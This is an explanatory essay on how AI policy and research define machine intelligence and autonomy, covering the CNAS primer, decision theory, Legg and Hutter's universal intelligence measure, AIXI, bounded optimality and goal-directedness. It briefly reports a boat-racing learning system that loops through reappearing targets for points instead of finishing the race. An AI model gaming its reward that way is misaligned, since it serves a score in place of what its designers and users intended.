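# Intelligence as choosing the best course of action, and autonomy as freedom to act

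## The two definitions and the terms they rest on

In AI policy, intelligence and autonomy are different properties of a machine. Intelligence is roughly how good the machine is at working out what to do, and autonomy is how much it may do without a person stepping in. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the word "autonomous" suggests a thinking robot and partly because people tend to give more work to machines that do it well. In 2018, two American analysts wrote short definitions for policymakers that distinguish the two.

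Both definitions come from *Artificial Intelligence: What Every Policymaker Needs to Know* (2018), a primer by Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that works on defense policy. They define a system's intelligence as its "ability to determine the best course of action to achieve its goals" across many different environments. They define autonomy only in passing, when they write that AI allows machines "greater autonomy, or freedom, to perform tasks on their own". Their definition of intelligence is close to one by the AI researcher Shane Legg, which appears in *Playing Taboo with Intelligence* as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", though Legg's is about achieving goals rather than determining how to achieve them.

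Scharre was a former Army Ranger who had worked on drone policy at the Pentagon, and Horowitz was a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, wrote the preface and wanted the primer to guide a CNAS task force on AI and national security. The task force had started that March with Work as co-chair. Scharre was its executive director, according to CNAS's *AI Task Force Press Briefing* (2018). So the intended readers were officials who would have to buy, regulate or negotiate over AI systems without being able to build one.

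Scharre knew from experience how badly policymakers lacked a vocabulary for autonomy. In the book *Army of None* (2018), Scharre recalls that a 2009 Air Force planning document raised the possibility of machines making lethal decisions without human input and asked for policy guidance. The Pentagon had no policy on autonomy, and nobody there was discussing one. A 2011 roadmap that Scharre helped to write settled little, keeping decisions about force under human control for the "foreseeable future". By 2012 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had given up on ranking machines by "levels of autonomy". *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) explains that different writers' levels rarely matched. United Nations talks on autonomous weapons had opened in 2014 without an agreed definition of such weapons, and the paper called the lack of clear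 basic terms "a recipe for disaster".

City governments had the same trouble. Horowitz and Lauren Kahn wrote in War on the Rocks in 2020 that the New York City council had voted unanimously in December 2017 for a task force on the algorithms the city used. One council member, who considered the bill essential, said of the algorithms, "I don't know what it is. I don't know how it works."

### What the words mean

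The definitions use some ordinary words in narrower senses than usual. An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a person or a thermostat. The phrase "AI agent" is much narrower and means an AI system, today usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks in many steps and uses tools such as a web browser or a command line. An agent's environment is whatever lies outside it and affects how its actions turn out. A chess program's environment is the board and the opponent, while a car's is the road, the weather and the other drivers. A program that plays superb chess and can do nothing else has rather little intelligence by the CNAS definition, because it chooses well in only one environment.

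A goal is the outcome, or the ranking of outcomes, that makes one action better than another. A system can have a goal without wanting anything, and the goal need not match what the designer had in mind. The CNAS primer describes a learning system in a boat-racing game whose goal was the game's score. The system looped through a group of targets that kept reappearing because it found that this earned more points than finishing the race. Anybody who wanted the boat to race would call this a failure, but it was an excellent choice under the definition of intelligence, because the definition concerns only the goal that the system actually has.

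A course of action is a plan or rule that says what to do, including what to do as new information arrives. A chess player, for example, needs a rule that gives a move for each position that might come up, because a fixed list of moves would be useless after the opponent's first reply. Such a rule exists in full for checkers. In 2007 researchers calculated the best move for every relevant position, about 100 trillion of them, so a computer can look up the best course of action. Chess has at least 10^40 possible positions, far too many to work through, so chess programs rely on rules of thumb and partial search. Most problems outside games are at least as hard to work through completely. For these problems, "best" is a standard that systems can approach to different degrees, but few will ever meet it exactly.

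Delegation means handing a decision to a person or a machine within stated limits while keeping the right to take it back. Scharre (2019), in *Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*, describes using autonomous systems as "predelegating authority," meaning that people decide in advance what the machine will do in a situation they have not yet seen. Scharre gives the example of the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which American leaders decided beforehand to attack if the Soviets shot down a reconnaissance plane over Cuba. When the Soviets did so, the leaders changed their minds. A machine programmed with the original decision and working correctly would have attacked.

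In the primer, autonomy is the total of such delegation, meaning the range of things that people permit and enable a system to do without their approval or intervention. A convenient name for this is "granted freedom", which is what "autonomy" means here unless qualified. The system needs the means as well as the permission, so an AI agent that is allowed to send email but has no email account is not free to send email. Defining autonomy as freedom was a change for Scharre and Horowitz, who in 2015 had defined it as "the ability of a machine to perform a task without human input". A machine can have the ability to do something without the freedom to do it. For example, a car may be able to cross the city by itself but not be allowed to because the law requires a driver.

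One sentence of the CNAS primer contains both definitions, in a passage about why AI systems surprise their users. People give a chess program or a self-driving car "the authority to determine the best course of action to achieve a goal". Determining the best course of action is intelligence, and the authority to do so is autonomy. Scharre and Horowitz add that this flexibility is the purpose of such a machine, because its makers cannot list the right action for every circumstance. The same flexibility means that the machine may do something its user neither expected nor wanted.

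### Automatic, automated, autonomous

Much writing on robots uses another scheme, which places machines on a scale from "automatic" through "automated" to "autonomous". *Army of None* explains it with household examples. An old mechanical thermostat is automatic. The user sets a temperature, and the device switches on the cooling or the heat when the room gets too hot or too cold. Each reading leads directly to one action, which anybody can predict. A programmable thermostat is automated. It responds to the day and the hour as well as the temperature, but a trained user who knows the settings can still work out what it will do.

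A self-driving car is autonomous on this scale. The passenger names a destination, and the car also has standing goals such as avoiding accidents. Engineers can't script each stop and lane change in advance, because they don't know where the traffic will be or when the lights will change, so the car has to choose its actions as it goes. On a closed track with no other vehicles, they could script every movement, and the car would not need to choose.

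The boundaries between these categories are less clear than the examples, and Scharre has put self-driving cars on both sides of one. In *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, Scharre (2015) listed them as "automated", alongside programmable thermostats, and wrote that people sometimes reserve "autonomous" for machines that learn or direct themselves in ways their code does not reveal. The example was the Nest, a thermostat that learns its owner's habits. Three years later, Scharre used the self-driving car as the standard example of an autonomous system. The cars had improved in the meantime, but they changed category because the earlier text draws the line at behavior that a reader of the code could not foresee, while the later one draws it at flexible pursuit of a goal.

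A further difficulty is that the boundary between "automated" and "autonomous" moves with the user's familiarity with the machine, which makes it a poor basis for regulation. *Army of None* gives the example of Scharre's own Nest thermostat. Scharre set it to 70 degrees Fahrenheit the night before the family came home from vacation, but they walked into a house at 84. A hallway sensor had detected no movement, so the device had gone back to its energy-saving setting for an empty house. Scharre had forgotten to switch off this simple rule. The Nest seemed to be acting on its own, though someone who remembered the rule would have seen it as automated. Scharre concludes that the difference between the two words is "principally in the mind of the user", and observes that people often call a machine autonomous while it is still a prospect and automated once they are used to it.

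The deepest dispute is about what the scale measures. *Artificial Intelligence: Power to the People* (2019), an essay in the journal *Ethics & International Affairs*, criticizes policymakers and scholars for using "automation", "autonomy" and "AI" almost interchangeably, and shows why the terms are hard to separate. If autonomy just means acting without an operator's intervention, automated machines are autonomous too. If an autonomous system must instead be able to "independently compose and select among different courses of action", then it differs from an automated one in its ability to reason, and autonomy becomes a kind of intelligence.

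The scale takes the second option. It ranks machines by how complex their decisions are, but labels the top rank with a word that elsewhere means freedom. (Scharre does count the machine's sophistication as one of three dimensions of autonomy.) By the CNAS primer's definition, even the mechanical thermostat has a little autonomy, since it turns on the heat in an empty house without anyone's approval. The primer also uses these words loosely. It lists six advantages under the heading "Autonomy" but describes five of them as benefits of "automation" or "automated systems". The scale is still useful as a rough guide to how hard a machine will be to predict, but how much people have allowed the machine to do has to be assessed separately.

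### Four machines

The CNAS primer's account of what AI could do is now out of date. In 2018 Scharre and Horowitz called all existing AI "narrow", meaning that each system was expert in a single domain, and they had good evidence at the time. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, had learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi, but it needed a separately trained version for each game and could not transfer what it had learned from one to another. The most general system in the primer performed 30 tasks inside a simulation, whereas a person could make coffee, take a phone call from work and then put on a toddler's shoes. In 2019 Scharre still expected human intelligence to remain the most advanced on the planet "for the foreseeable future".

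Today's AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and the model that writes the code can also draft a contract or prove a theorem. The two definitions still apply because they never depended on AI being narrow. The definition of intelligence requires success in many environments, which limited every machine's score in 2018 but now favors the best machines.

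Four machines, three of them familiar to Scharre and Horowitz and one that is newer, show how differently choice and freedom can combine.

A land mine's only choice is whether to explode, and a simple switch determines that. Once armed, it is free to kill whoever sets it off, and nobody can stop it. Scharre compares it with a toaster, which also has a very simple mechanism and runs without human intervention once started. A toaster's mistake, however, only ruins a slice of bread. The mine is also a difficult case for the idea of delegation, because the soldier who laid it may keep the right to take the decision back but cannot use that right when a child walks across the field.

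A chess program chooses its move from more continuations than any person could examine, but it is free only to make legal moves in that game. AlphaZero surpassed human level after four hours of playing against itself. Even the programmer of such a system may not be able to predict its next move, but this causes little concern because the program can do nothing worse than lose the game.

A self-driving car chooses when to stop, go and change lanes, and perhaps which route to take. It is free to act on these choices in traffic, but a person picks the destination. Scharre used this example in CNAS's *Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015) to persuade diplomats to ask which tasks a machine performs on its own before they call the whole machine autonomous.

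An AI agent that writes software chooses which files to read, what code to write, which tests to run and what to try when a test fails. It is free to do whatever its permissions and tools allow, and these vary far more than they do for the mine or the chess program. One company may confine the agent to a copy of the project with no internet connection and have an engineer approve every command. Another may let the same agent run overnight with the passwords to live servers.

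## Intelligence as the quality of choices

A software agent may choose its commands equally well whether an engineer approves each one or lets it run overnight. Judging how well it chooses requires defining the "best" course of action when outcomes are uncertain. The usual definition comes from decision theory, the mathematical study of choice.

### Expected value and shortfall

To find the best option, list everything the agent could do, then list the possible outcomes of each option and their probabilities. Give every outcome a value, which is a number for how well it serves the goal. Multiply each outcome's value by its probability and add up the results for each option. The total is the option's expected value, and the best option is the one with the highest total. In symbols,

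EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) × V(o)

where a is an action, o is an outcome, P(o | a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes that action, and V(o) is the outcome's value. The sign Σ means adding up over all the possible outcomes.

Suppose a driver wants to spend as little time as possible getting to work. The direct route crosses a bridge and takes 20 minutes if the bridge is open, which has a probability of 0.7, or 80 minutes if it is closed. A detour always takes 45 minutes. The bridge route averages 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 80 = 38 minutes, so the driver should take the bridge. (Minutes are a cost here, so the best option has the fewest.)

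The detour would take the driver an average of 7 minutes longer than the best route. This is the detour's shortfall, the gap between its expected value and that of the best option available. The smaller an agent's shortfalls, the higher its decision quality.

A driver who heads for the bridge on a morning when it is closed arrives 35 minutes later than by the detour, but still made the right choice, because the driver had no way of knowing about the closure. A driver who takes the detour on a hunch and then hears that the bridge was closed made a bad choice and got lucky. One morning's arrival time is therefore weak evidence of how good a driver's decisions are, though a year of arrival times would be strong evidence.

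The driver's estimate of the probability doesn't have to be very accurate, either. The bridge is the better route whenever its chance of being open is above 35/60, or about 0.58. A driver who thinks the chance is 0.9 is wrong but still makes the right choice, while one who thinks it is 0.5 takes the detour and loses time on average.

Suppose the driver can spend 3 minutes finding out whether the bridge is open. If it is, the trip takes 23 minutes. If it isn't, the driver takes the detour and arrives after 48. Checking first and then choosing the road is also a single course of action, and it averages 0.7 × 23 + 0.3 × 48 = 30.5 minutes, compared with 38 for driving straight to the bridge. So driving straight to the bridge, which had no shortfall before, now has one of 7.5 minutes, although the roads are the same. Without the time spent checking, the average would be 27.5 minutes, so even a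 10-minute check would be worth making.

The ranking also depends on the goal. If the driver has to catch a train that leaves in 46 minutes, the average travel time no longer matters. The detour catches the train every time. The bridge catches it 70 percent of the time, and so does checking first, which takes 48 minutes on a bad day. When an agent can only reach or miss a goal, the best action is the one most likely to succeed. The roboticist James Albus built a definition of intelligence on that idea in 1991. NIST, the American standards agency, adopted his definition, under which appropriate action "increases the probability of success", in *Measuring Performance of Systems with Autonomy*, a white paper prepared for a workshop in 2000. Expected value covers both this case, if a caught train counts as 1 and a missed train as 0, and the commute, where every minute matters.

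AI researchers did not always use such a standard. According to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the field's earlier definition of intelligence, so far as it had one, was about producing a plan guaranteed to reach a fixed goal. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, objects that the real world has no guarantees and many tradeoffs, since nobody wants to reach a place if it means dying on the way.

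A choice can be right and still turn out badly. Legg and Hutter (2007), *Universal Intelligence*, illustrate this with a game. A questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to the first and asks, "Yes or No?" A player who says yes gets the note, and a player who says no does not. The questioner then moves on to the next note. After a dozen rounds, any sensible player is saying yes every time. But in the 13th round, the questioner shoots a player who says yes. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and survive by what Legg and Hutter call "dumb luck", but they still consider yes the more intelligent answer, given what the player knew.

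### Determining and achieving

That verdict fits the CNAS definition, which is about *determining* the best course of action, better than Legg and Hutter's own, which is about *achieving* goals. The difference usually doesn't matter, because agents that choose well tend to succeed. But success also depends on luck and on means such as money, tools and hands. Luck averages out over many trials, but an agent's means still affect its results.

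Legg and Hutter arrived at the word "achieve" by collecting psychologists' definitions of human intelligence and looking for what the definitions had in common. Most described an individual who deals with an environment, succeeds in it by some standard, and can adapt to unforeseen situations. Psychologists rarely have to separate good choices from the means to carry them out, since most of the people they test can at least speak or hold a pencil, but machines differ far more in what they can physically do.

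In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, John McCarthy (2007), one of the founders of AI research, defines intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world". This definition excludes the other parts of that ability, such as strength, equipment and access. An earlier memo in McCarthy's files, *Defining intelligence* (1983), describes an intelligent entity as good at understanding its situation and good at deciding what to do, given its goals. It adds that successful action may demonstrate the understanding but "isn't identical with it".

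McCarthy did not think this settled much. The memo starts by calling the definition of intelligence a rather fruitless exercise for AI, which needs to find and study particular mechanisms such as search, pattern matching and learning from experience. In 2007 McCarthy still answered "Not yet" to the question of whether there was a solid definition of intelligence that did not refer to human intelligence, because nobody could say in general which computations should be called intelligent. The phrase "the computational part" therefore distinguishes intelligence from physical strength and wealth, but does not provide a way to measure intelligence.

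The NIST white paper instead treats the capacity for solving problems, which it calls "intellect", as only one component of intelligence, alongside sensing, storing knowledge and turning decisions into successful action. Strength in either intellect or sensing may make up for weakness in the other. This is a reasonable view for an engineer who has to build a whole robot and can spend the budget on either one.

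A brilliant planner with no means to act is a good test of these definitions. Suppose the planner knows a town's roads, buses and weather forecast, and works out the evacuation that would save the most people from a flood, but is sealed in a room and can't tell anybody. By McCarthy's definition it is highly intelligent and lacks only the other parts of the ability to achieve its goal. But it has failed in the ordinary sense of "achieve", and a mediocre official with a telephone would achieve more.

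The CNAS wording leads to the same answer as McCarthy's only if "ability" covers the choices a system would make in other situations. A planner that cannot act has only one option, which is to do nothing. Anything with a single option picks the best one available, so in that room the planner and a brick both have a shortfall of zero. The planner is cleverer than the brick because of what it would choose if it had other options. To find that out, a tester would have to question it or try it somewhere it can act.

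Legg and Hutter can respond similarly. They require success across many environments, and the sealed room is only one of them. In an environment where its telephone works, the planner will do very well. In their mathematics, an agent is a rule for choosing the next signal to send, and the environment determines the signal's effects. A cut telephone line is therefore a feature of one environment, in which all agents do equally badly, and it does not lower the planner's score elsewhere. The planner would stop counting as intelligent only if it could never send a signal in any environment.

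Legg and Hutter would accept that result, because they want to measure how useful and powerful a machine is, and a silent genius is neither. They write that if an agent has no desire to affect its environment, its intelligence is unobservable and of no practical consequence. They also criticize a rival test, in which a machine answers a series of set problems, arguing that success in the real world takes more than an "insightful spectator".

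For policy, "determine" is still the better word. If intelligence meant actually achieving goals, an agency could make a system more intelligent by giving it a telephone, a budget and a password, without changing how it makes decisions. Those things are part of the freedom it has been granted, so the two definitions would overlap. An official who heard that a system had become "more intelligent" would not know whether its makers had improved its judgment or extended its access. The drawback of "determine" is that testers can't rely on results in the field, because those results depend on the system's equipment as well as its judgment.

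For a system to "determine" a course of action also has to mean that it works out the steps in enough detail for someone with the right means to follow them. In *A Theory of Intelligences* (2024), the biologist Michael Hochberg divides intelligence into planning, which breaks a complex goal into a sequence of smaller ones, and solving, which resolves the uncertainty in each of them. He points out that identifying the most promising path is not enough to reach a goal. For example, a mathematician may see that a theorem would follow from three lemmas but be unable to prove any of them. The mathematician has the means and permission to act, but the plan is unfinished because the hard thinking lies in proving the lemmas.

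### A score for every environment at once

Expected value ranks the options in one situation. Both definitions refer to many environments, so a measure of intelligence has to combine an agent's performance in all of them. Legg and Hutter found a way to combine it into a single number.

In Legg and Hutter's setup, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that indicates how well things are going. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Legg and Hutter use rewards because they can't assume that every machine understands language, just as a trainer gives a dog treats because it can't understand an explanation. In one example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will come up heads and wins a dollar when it is right. If the coins are fair, it should always guess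 one, but an intelligent agent that sees too many heads will suspect that the coins are biased and change its guess.

The formula for an agent's intelligence is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

and its symbols have these meanings:

- π (the Greek letter pi) is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it chooses its next action from everything that has happened so far.
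- μ (mu) is an environment, which gives the probability of each possible observation and reward after any history.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the value that the agent obtains in the environment, meaning the total reward it can expect there.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The program has to run on some particular universal computer, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine.
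- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Every extra bit of program length cuts it in half.
- Υ (upsilon) is the total, which they call the agent's universal intelligence.

The cap on rewards settles how much the distant future counts. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn with one that earns 0.2 per turn for 80 turns while it explores, then 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the explorer leads by 936 to 900. Which agent is better depends on how much weight later rewards get, and someone has to choose that weight. When an environment can give out a total reward of only 1, that choice is already part of the environment.

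The weights are needed because there are infinitely many environments, and equal positive weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter favor simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They illustrate it with an intelligence test question that asks what comes after 2, 4, 6, 8. Nearly everyone answers 10, but the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers, and its fifth value is 58. Test writers mark 10 as correct because the rule behind it is simpler, and Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward the same preference for simpler rules.

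The scores rank simple agents in a sensible order. An agent that acts at random does badly. One that keeps a table of which actions have paid off does better, and one that also looks two steps ahead does better still, because it will give up a small reward now for a larger one on the next turn. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, ranks below the agent with the table because chess is a fairly complex environment, which gives it little weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in any other environment.

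AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had devised earlier, has the highest score. Like the driver at the bridge, AIXI takes the action with the highest expected reward, but it considers every environment that a computer could simulate and gives each a probability based on its simplicity and on what has happened so far. No real machine can run AIXI, because no program can calculate K in every case. The intelligence score cannot be calculated exactly for the same reason. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a computer can approach the true score only in the limit, so a practical test has to use an approximation.

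To see how the formula works, suppose there are only three environments, which take one, two and three bits to describe (real ones take many more). A generalist does fairly well in all three, while a specialist is perfect at chess and poor at everything else.

| Environment | K | Weight | Generalist's value | Specialist's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating pattern | 1 | 1/2 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Maze | 2 | 1/4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
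| Chess | 3 | 1/8 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| **Weighted total** | | | **0.525** | **0.225** |

The generalist wins easily. If we reverse the weights, so that chess counts for 1/2 and the repeating pattern for 1/8, the generalist still scores 0.525. The specialist now scores 0.0125 + 0.05 + 0.5 = 0.5625 and moves ahead, although neither agent has changed.

### The trouble with the reference machine

The choice of reference machine can reverse the weights, because a program's length depends on the language it is written in. On a machine with a built-in command for chess, a very short program describes chess, while a repeating pattern may need a longer one. No universal computer is mathematically the correct one to use.

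Mathematicians who study Kolmogorov complexity usually don't worry about the choice of machine. A translator lets a program written for one machine run on another, and it adds at most a fixed number of bits to any description, which hardly matters when the description is very long. In Legg and Hutter's formula, however, each bit doubles or halves an environment's weight. A translator of 100 bits, tiny for software, could change the relative weight of two environments by a factor of more than 10^30.

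Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that the ranking of agents could change with the reference machine. Hutter and the computer scientist Jan Leike later showed how much it could change in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015), whose results they described as "entirely negative". They proved that for any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, some reference machine puts its score as close as one likes to the maximum. They also proved that AIXI can score close to the minimum.

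One of the proofs uses an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. A computer can simulate this environment, so it belongs in the sum. One can then choose a reference machine that describes the environment very briefly, so that the environment gets, say, 99.9 percent of the weight. AIXI now scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999.

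AIXI can also go wrong if the machine that determines its initial beliefs is badly chosen. Leike and Hutter construct one that makes AIXI almost certain that any departure from some fixed routine leads to a reward of 0 forever. AIXI then sticks to the routine as long as the reward is tolerable, and it never discovers its mistake because it never tries anything else. If the routine guesses every third digit of a sequence correctly and the others wrongly, AIXI goes on guessing that way, although tossing a coin would be right half the time. Pure prediction is much less prone to such errors, because a forecaster finds out the right answer whatever the forecast was, while an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

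Leike and Hutter conclude that the intelligence score is subjective and that AIXI is a "relative theory" of intelligence but may still serve as a gold standard for AI.

Legg and Hutter had already suggested a reply in 2007, which is to allow only simple reference machines. They expected that switching between two simple machines would make little difference to highly intelligent agents, which do well in environments of every kind, and they found that natural choices of machine did not much affect the ranking of their simple example agents. This reply has some force, because Leike and Hutter themselves call their bad machines unnatural and their proofs concern the worst case. The proofs do not show that switching between two sensible machines would change whether Deep Blue ranks as more intelligent than a person.

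The difficulty is in saying what makes a machine natural. In 2010, Markus Müller imagined machines taking turns simulating one another, with short translators more likely than long ones, and looked for the machines that would appear most often in the long run. The process never settles into stable frequencies. Another proposal accepts a machine only if a short program can translate between it and some agreed standard, but somebody has to choose the standard. This test might not exclude much, either. For one of Leike and Hutter's bad machines, the translator in one direction needs only about 10 bits to make AIXI stick to any routine that earns more than a thousandth of the maximum reward. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) returned to the question but offered no better answer.

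Another repair is to change the agent. Tor Lattimore designed one that explores more than AIXI does, and its average performance approaches the best possible whatever the reference machine. To achieve this, it tries actions that it has good reason to think are disastrous. Leike and Hutter doubt that approaching the best possible performance is a good standard for intelligence, since an agent can also meet it by falling into a trap where no action makes any difference, so that everything it does from then on counts as optimal. Better exploration also leaves the weights in the formula as arbitrary as before.

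Two agents can be ranked without choosing weights if one does at least as well as the other in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that this never happens across all the environments a computer can simulate, because for any agent, some environment rewards exactly what it does and punishes whatever a rival would do differently. But this result depends on including every environment, however perverse. In the small example above, an agent that scored 0.7 in all three environments would beat the generalist under any weights.

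The economics of decision-making offers a more radical response. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes Legg and Hutter's attempt to relate intelligence to how well an agent decides in many environments, but rejects their use of Occam's razor to weight those environments. If this is right, there is no point in looking for the natural reference machine, because the weights should not be based on simplicity. Whether an agent will face a simple world is an empirical question, and an agent designed for hospitals should do well in hospitals, however many bits it takes to describe them.

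The same lesson applies to the CNAS definition, which mentions "many different environments" without listing or weighting them. Anyone who calls one system more intelligent than another has weighted the environments, usually without noticing, and it is better to do so openly. Engineers often do. NIST's *Measuring Performance and Intelligence of Intelligent Systems* (2001) has testers define a system's job in advance and measure how well the system does it, without assessing its general knowledge. A regulator who cares about several jobs can ask for a separate score on each. In the example, a buyer learns more from the separate scores, "0.6, 0.6, 0.6" and "0.1, 0.2, 1.0", than from the weighted totals, 0.525 and 0.225, and the choice of reference machine cannot change the separate scores.

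### Limited time and computation

This account leaves out the effort of working out what to do. The driver at the bridge only had to compare two routes with a little arithmetic, but a chess player has limited time and can't work through the whole game. A calculation that finds the move with the highest expected value is useless if it finishes after the game ends.

The economist Herbert Simon made this complaint in the 1950s about economists, who described people as if they always knew their options and picked the best. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Simon introduced the term "bounded rationality" as part of a campaign against that assumption. In 1955 he had called for a theory of rational behavior "compatible with the access to information and the computational capacities" that living things really have. That phrase covers two limits. The driver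 who can't see the bridge lacks information, which expected value already allows for. The chess player can see the whole board and lacks only the time to think it through, a limit that the standard definition of the best action has trouble accounting for.

Russell asks what an agent should do if it can't calculate what it should do, and says the question has no answer. Telling the agent to take the action with the highest expected value doesn't help, because it can't find that action. Russell concludes that the idea of *the* rational action makes no sense for a limited machine, and that AI researchers who set out to build perfect maximizers would never make progress.

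Russell's alternative, called bounded optimality, is to look for the best program that a given machine can run. Each program is judged by how well it does on average on that machine, in the kinds of environment where it will have to work, given that the world keeps changing while the program thinks. A program is bounded optimal if no other program does better. At least one such program always exists, because a real machine has finite speed and memory and can run only a finite number of programs.

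Suppose, for example, that the driver's phone has two programs for finding a route across town. The thorough program compares every street and finds a 25-minute route, but the driver has to wait 12 minutes for it. The quick program finds a 30-minute route almost at once. The thorough program gets the driver there in 37 minutes and the quick one in 30, so the quick one is better, although it picks the worse route. On a phone ten times as fast, the thorough program needs only 1.2 minutes and gets the driver there in 26.2, so it is now the better one. Someone who compared only the routes would prefer the thorough program on both phones. In a more urgent example from an essay on Edge, a website where scientists write for general readers, deciding to pull a pedestrian out of the path of a car is not much use if the decision takes more than a few seconds.

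A bounded-optimal program will sometimes make poor choices. The quick program will occasionally miss a shortcut, but making it search longer every time would be a mistake. Russell reports that many researchers now explain human errors in the same way, as the result of a mind that is well designed for its limited hardware. He hints at a danger in this reasoning when he notes that it works "if you make enough assumptions". Almost any blunder looks sensible if one can invent a limitation to excuse it, so the explanation is only as good as the independent evidence for the limitation.

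Russell proposes that a program decide when to stop thinking by treating each calculation as an action, weighing the time it takes against its benefit, and doing first the calculations expected to improve its decision fastest. A good chess player doesn't spend time on how to win if the opponent replies with a silly move, because the opponent probably won't. Similarly, the driver's 3-minute check was worth making because the answer could change the route. Working out whether the bridge's chance of being open is 0.70 or 0.72 would waste time, since the driver would take the same route either way.

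A best program can exist even if nobody can find it. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, an early paper by Russell and the computer scientist Devika Subramanian, addresses this problem. It gives exact definitions and identifies a class of designs for which a computer can find the best configuration efficiently. It also proposes a weaker standard that may be easier to work with. The paper suggests that AI as a whole could usefully be seen as the study of bounded optimality, but adds that this claim "may, or may not, stand the test of time". For most machines and most of the real world, bounded optimality is still an ideal that designers can aim at, much as "best" is in chess. A program is bounded optimal only for a certain machine in a certain class of environments, and the designer has to specify both.

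Legg and Hutter reject definitions of intelligence that include limited resources, such as those of the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Pei Wang. They call such limits "either superfluous, or wrong". If every possible machine has limited resources, there is no need to mention them. If somebody discovered a way to build unimaginably powerful computers, it would be odd to deny that the resulting machines were intelligent just because they had computing power to spare. They argue that a rat that could learn and solve problems as well as a person would be as intelligent as a person, but not more intelligent because its brain was smaller. They would rather treat efficiency, the amount of intelligence a system gets from each unit of computation, as a separate quality.

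The rat example is persuasive, but it is about comparing two finished systems. Russell asks what a designer should build for a particular machine, and the answer has to take that machine's limits into account. Both views imply that anyone testing an AI system should report how much computing power and time it had. Whether the thorough route-finder makes better decisions than its rival depends on the phone, so a test on the faster phone would mislead a driver who owns the slower one.

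## Objections to defining intelligence by goals and choices

The two route-finders were easy to compare because everybody knew their purpose. The purpose of most machines is less clear, and some critics argue that a definition of intelligence based on goals is empty without an explanation of what it takes to have a goal. Others accept that machines have goals but deny that choosing good ways to achieve them amounts to intelligence.

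### Does everything have a goal?

The charge of emptiness rests on a short argument:

1. A system is intelligent to the extent that it chooses the best actions for its goals.
2. For any behavior whatever, one can describe a goal that the behavior serves perfectly.
3. The definition contains no rule for deciding which goals a system really has.
4. So anything can count as perfectly intelligent.

If intelligence means choosing the best action for one's goals, almost anything can count as intelligent if we attribute the right goal to it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the example of a lectern in a lecture hall. Suppose it believes that it stands at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. It then always makes the right choice by staying where it is. Similarly, a chess program that loses every game would count as highly intelligent if its goal were to lose.

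Dennett answered the objection by distinguishing three ways to predict what a thing will do. People can apply physics to its parts. They can assume that it will work as its designer intended, as most of us do when we set an alarm clock without opening it. Or they can assume that it has goals and some information about its surroundings, and work out what it ought to do. Dennett called this last method the "intentional stance" and held that a thing has goals if the method is useful for predicting its behavior. The method is no use for the lectern, because anybody who knows that a lectern is heavy furniture already expects it to stay put. It works well for a good chess program, because someone who has never seen the code can still predict that the program will take an unguarded queen.

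The AI researcher Richard Sutton brought this idea into the definition of intelligence in a 2016 essay, which Matuschak summarizes in *Rich Sutton*. Sutton accepts McCarthy's goal-based definition but asks how anyone can know whether a thermostat is trying to achieve a goal. He says the answer depends on who is asking. A resident understands the thermostat best as a device that aims to keep the house at a certain temperature, while a repair technician does better to think about its wiring. For Sutton, a system is goal-seeking if people can understand it more usefully through its outcomes than through its mechanisms.

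On this view, whether a system has a goal depends partly on who is observing it, which many people find hard to accept. An engineer who could trace every calculation in the chess program would never need to mention winning, which might suggest that the program has no goal. Dennett replies to such cases that the engineer would miss a real pattern. A hundred chess programs with completely different code will all take the same unguarded queen, and only someone who knows that they are playing to win can see why.

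The boat-racing program from the CNAS primer shows that the stance can also correct a mistaken guess. Observers who assume the boat is trying to finish the race will predict its movements badly, but if they assume it is trying to score points, they will predict its loops through the targets.

### Measuring goal-directedness

"Useful for prediction" is still vague, so *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a way to measure it. In the paper's main example, a mouse starts in the middle of a corridor with cheese at either the left or the right end. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and goes toward it 80 percent of the time. The aim is to measure how strongly this behavior suggests that the mouse is after the cheese.

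To find out, imagine a forecaster who assumes that the mouse has this goal and gives a probability for each move. The forecaster may assume any level of skill, because a clumsy animal can have a goal too. For each level of skill, the forecast is the most random behavior that reaches that level, so it builds in nothing about the mouse beyond the goal. MacDermott and colleagues take the best of these forecasts and compare it with blind guessing:

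score = average of [log p − log(1/n)]

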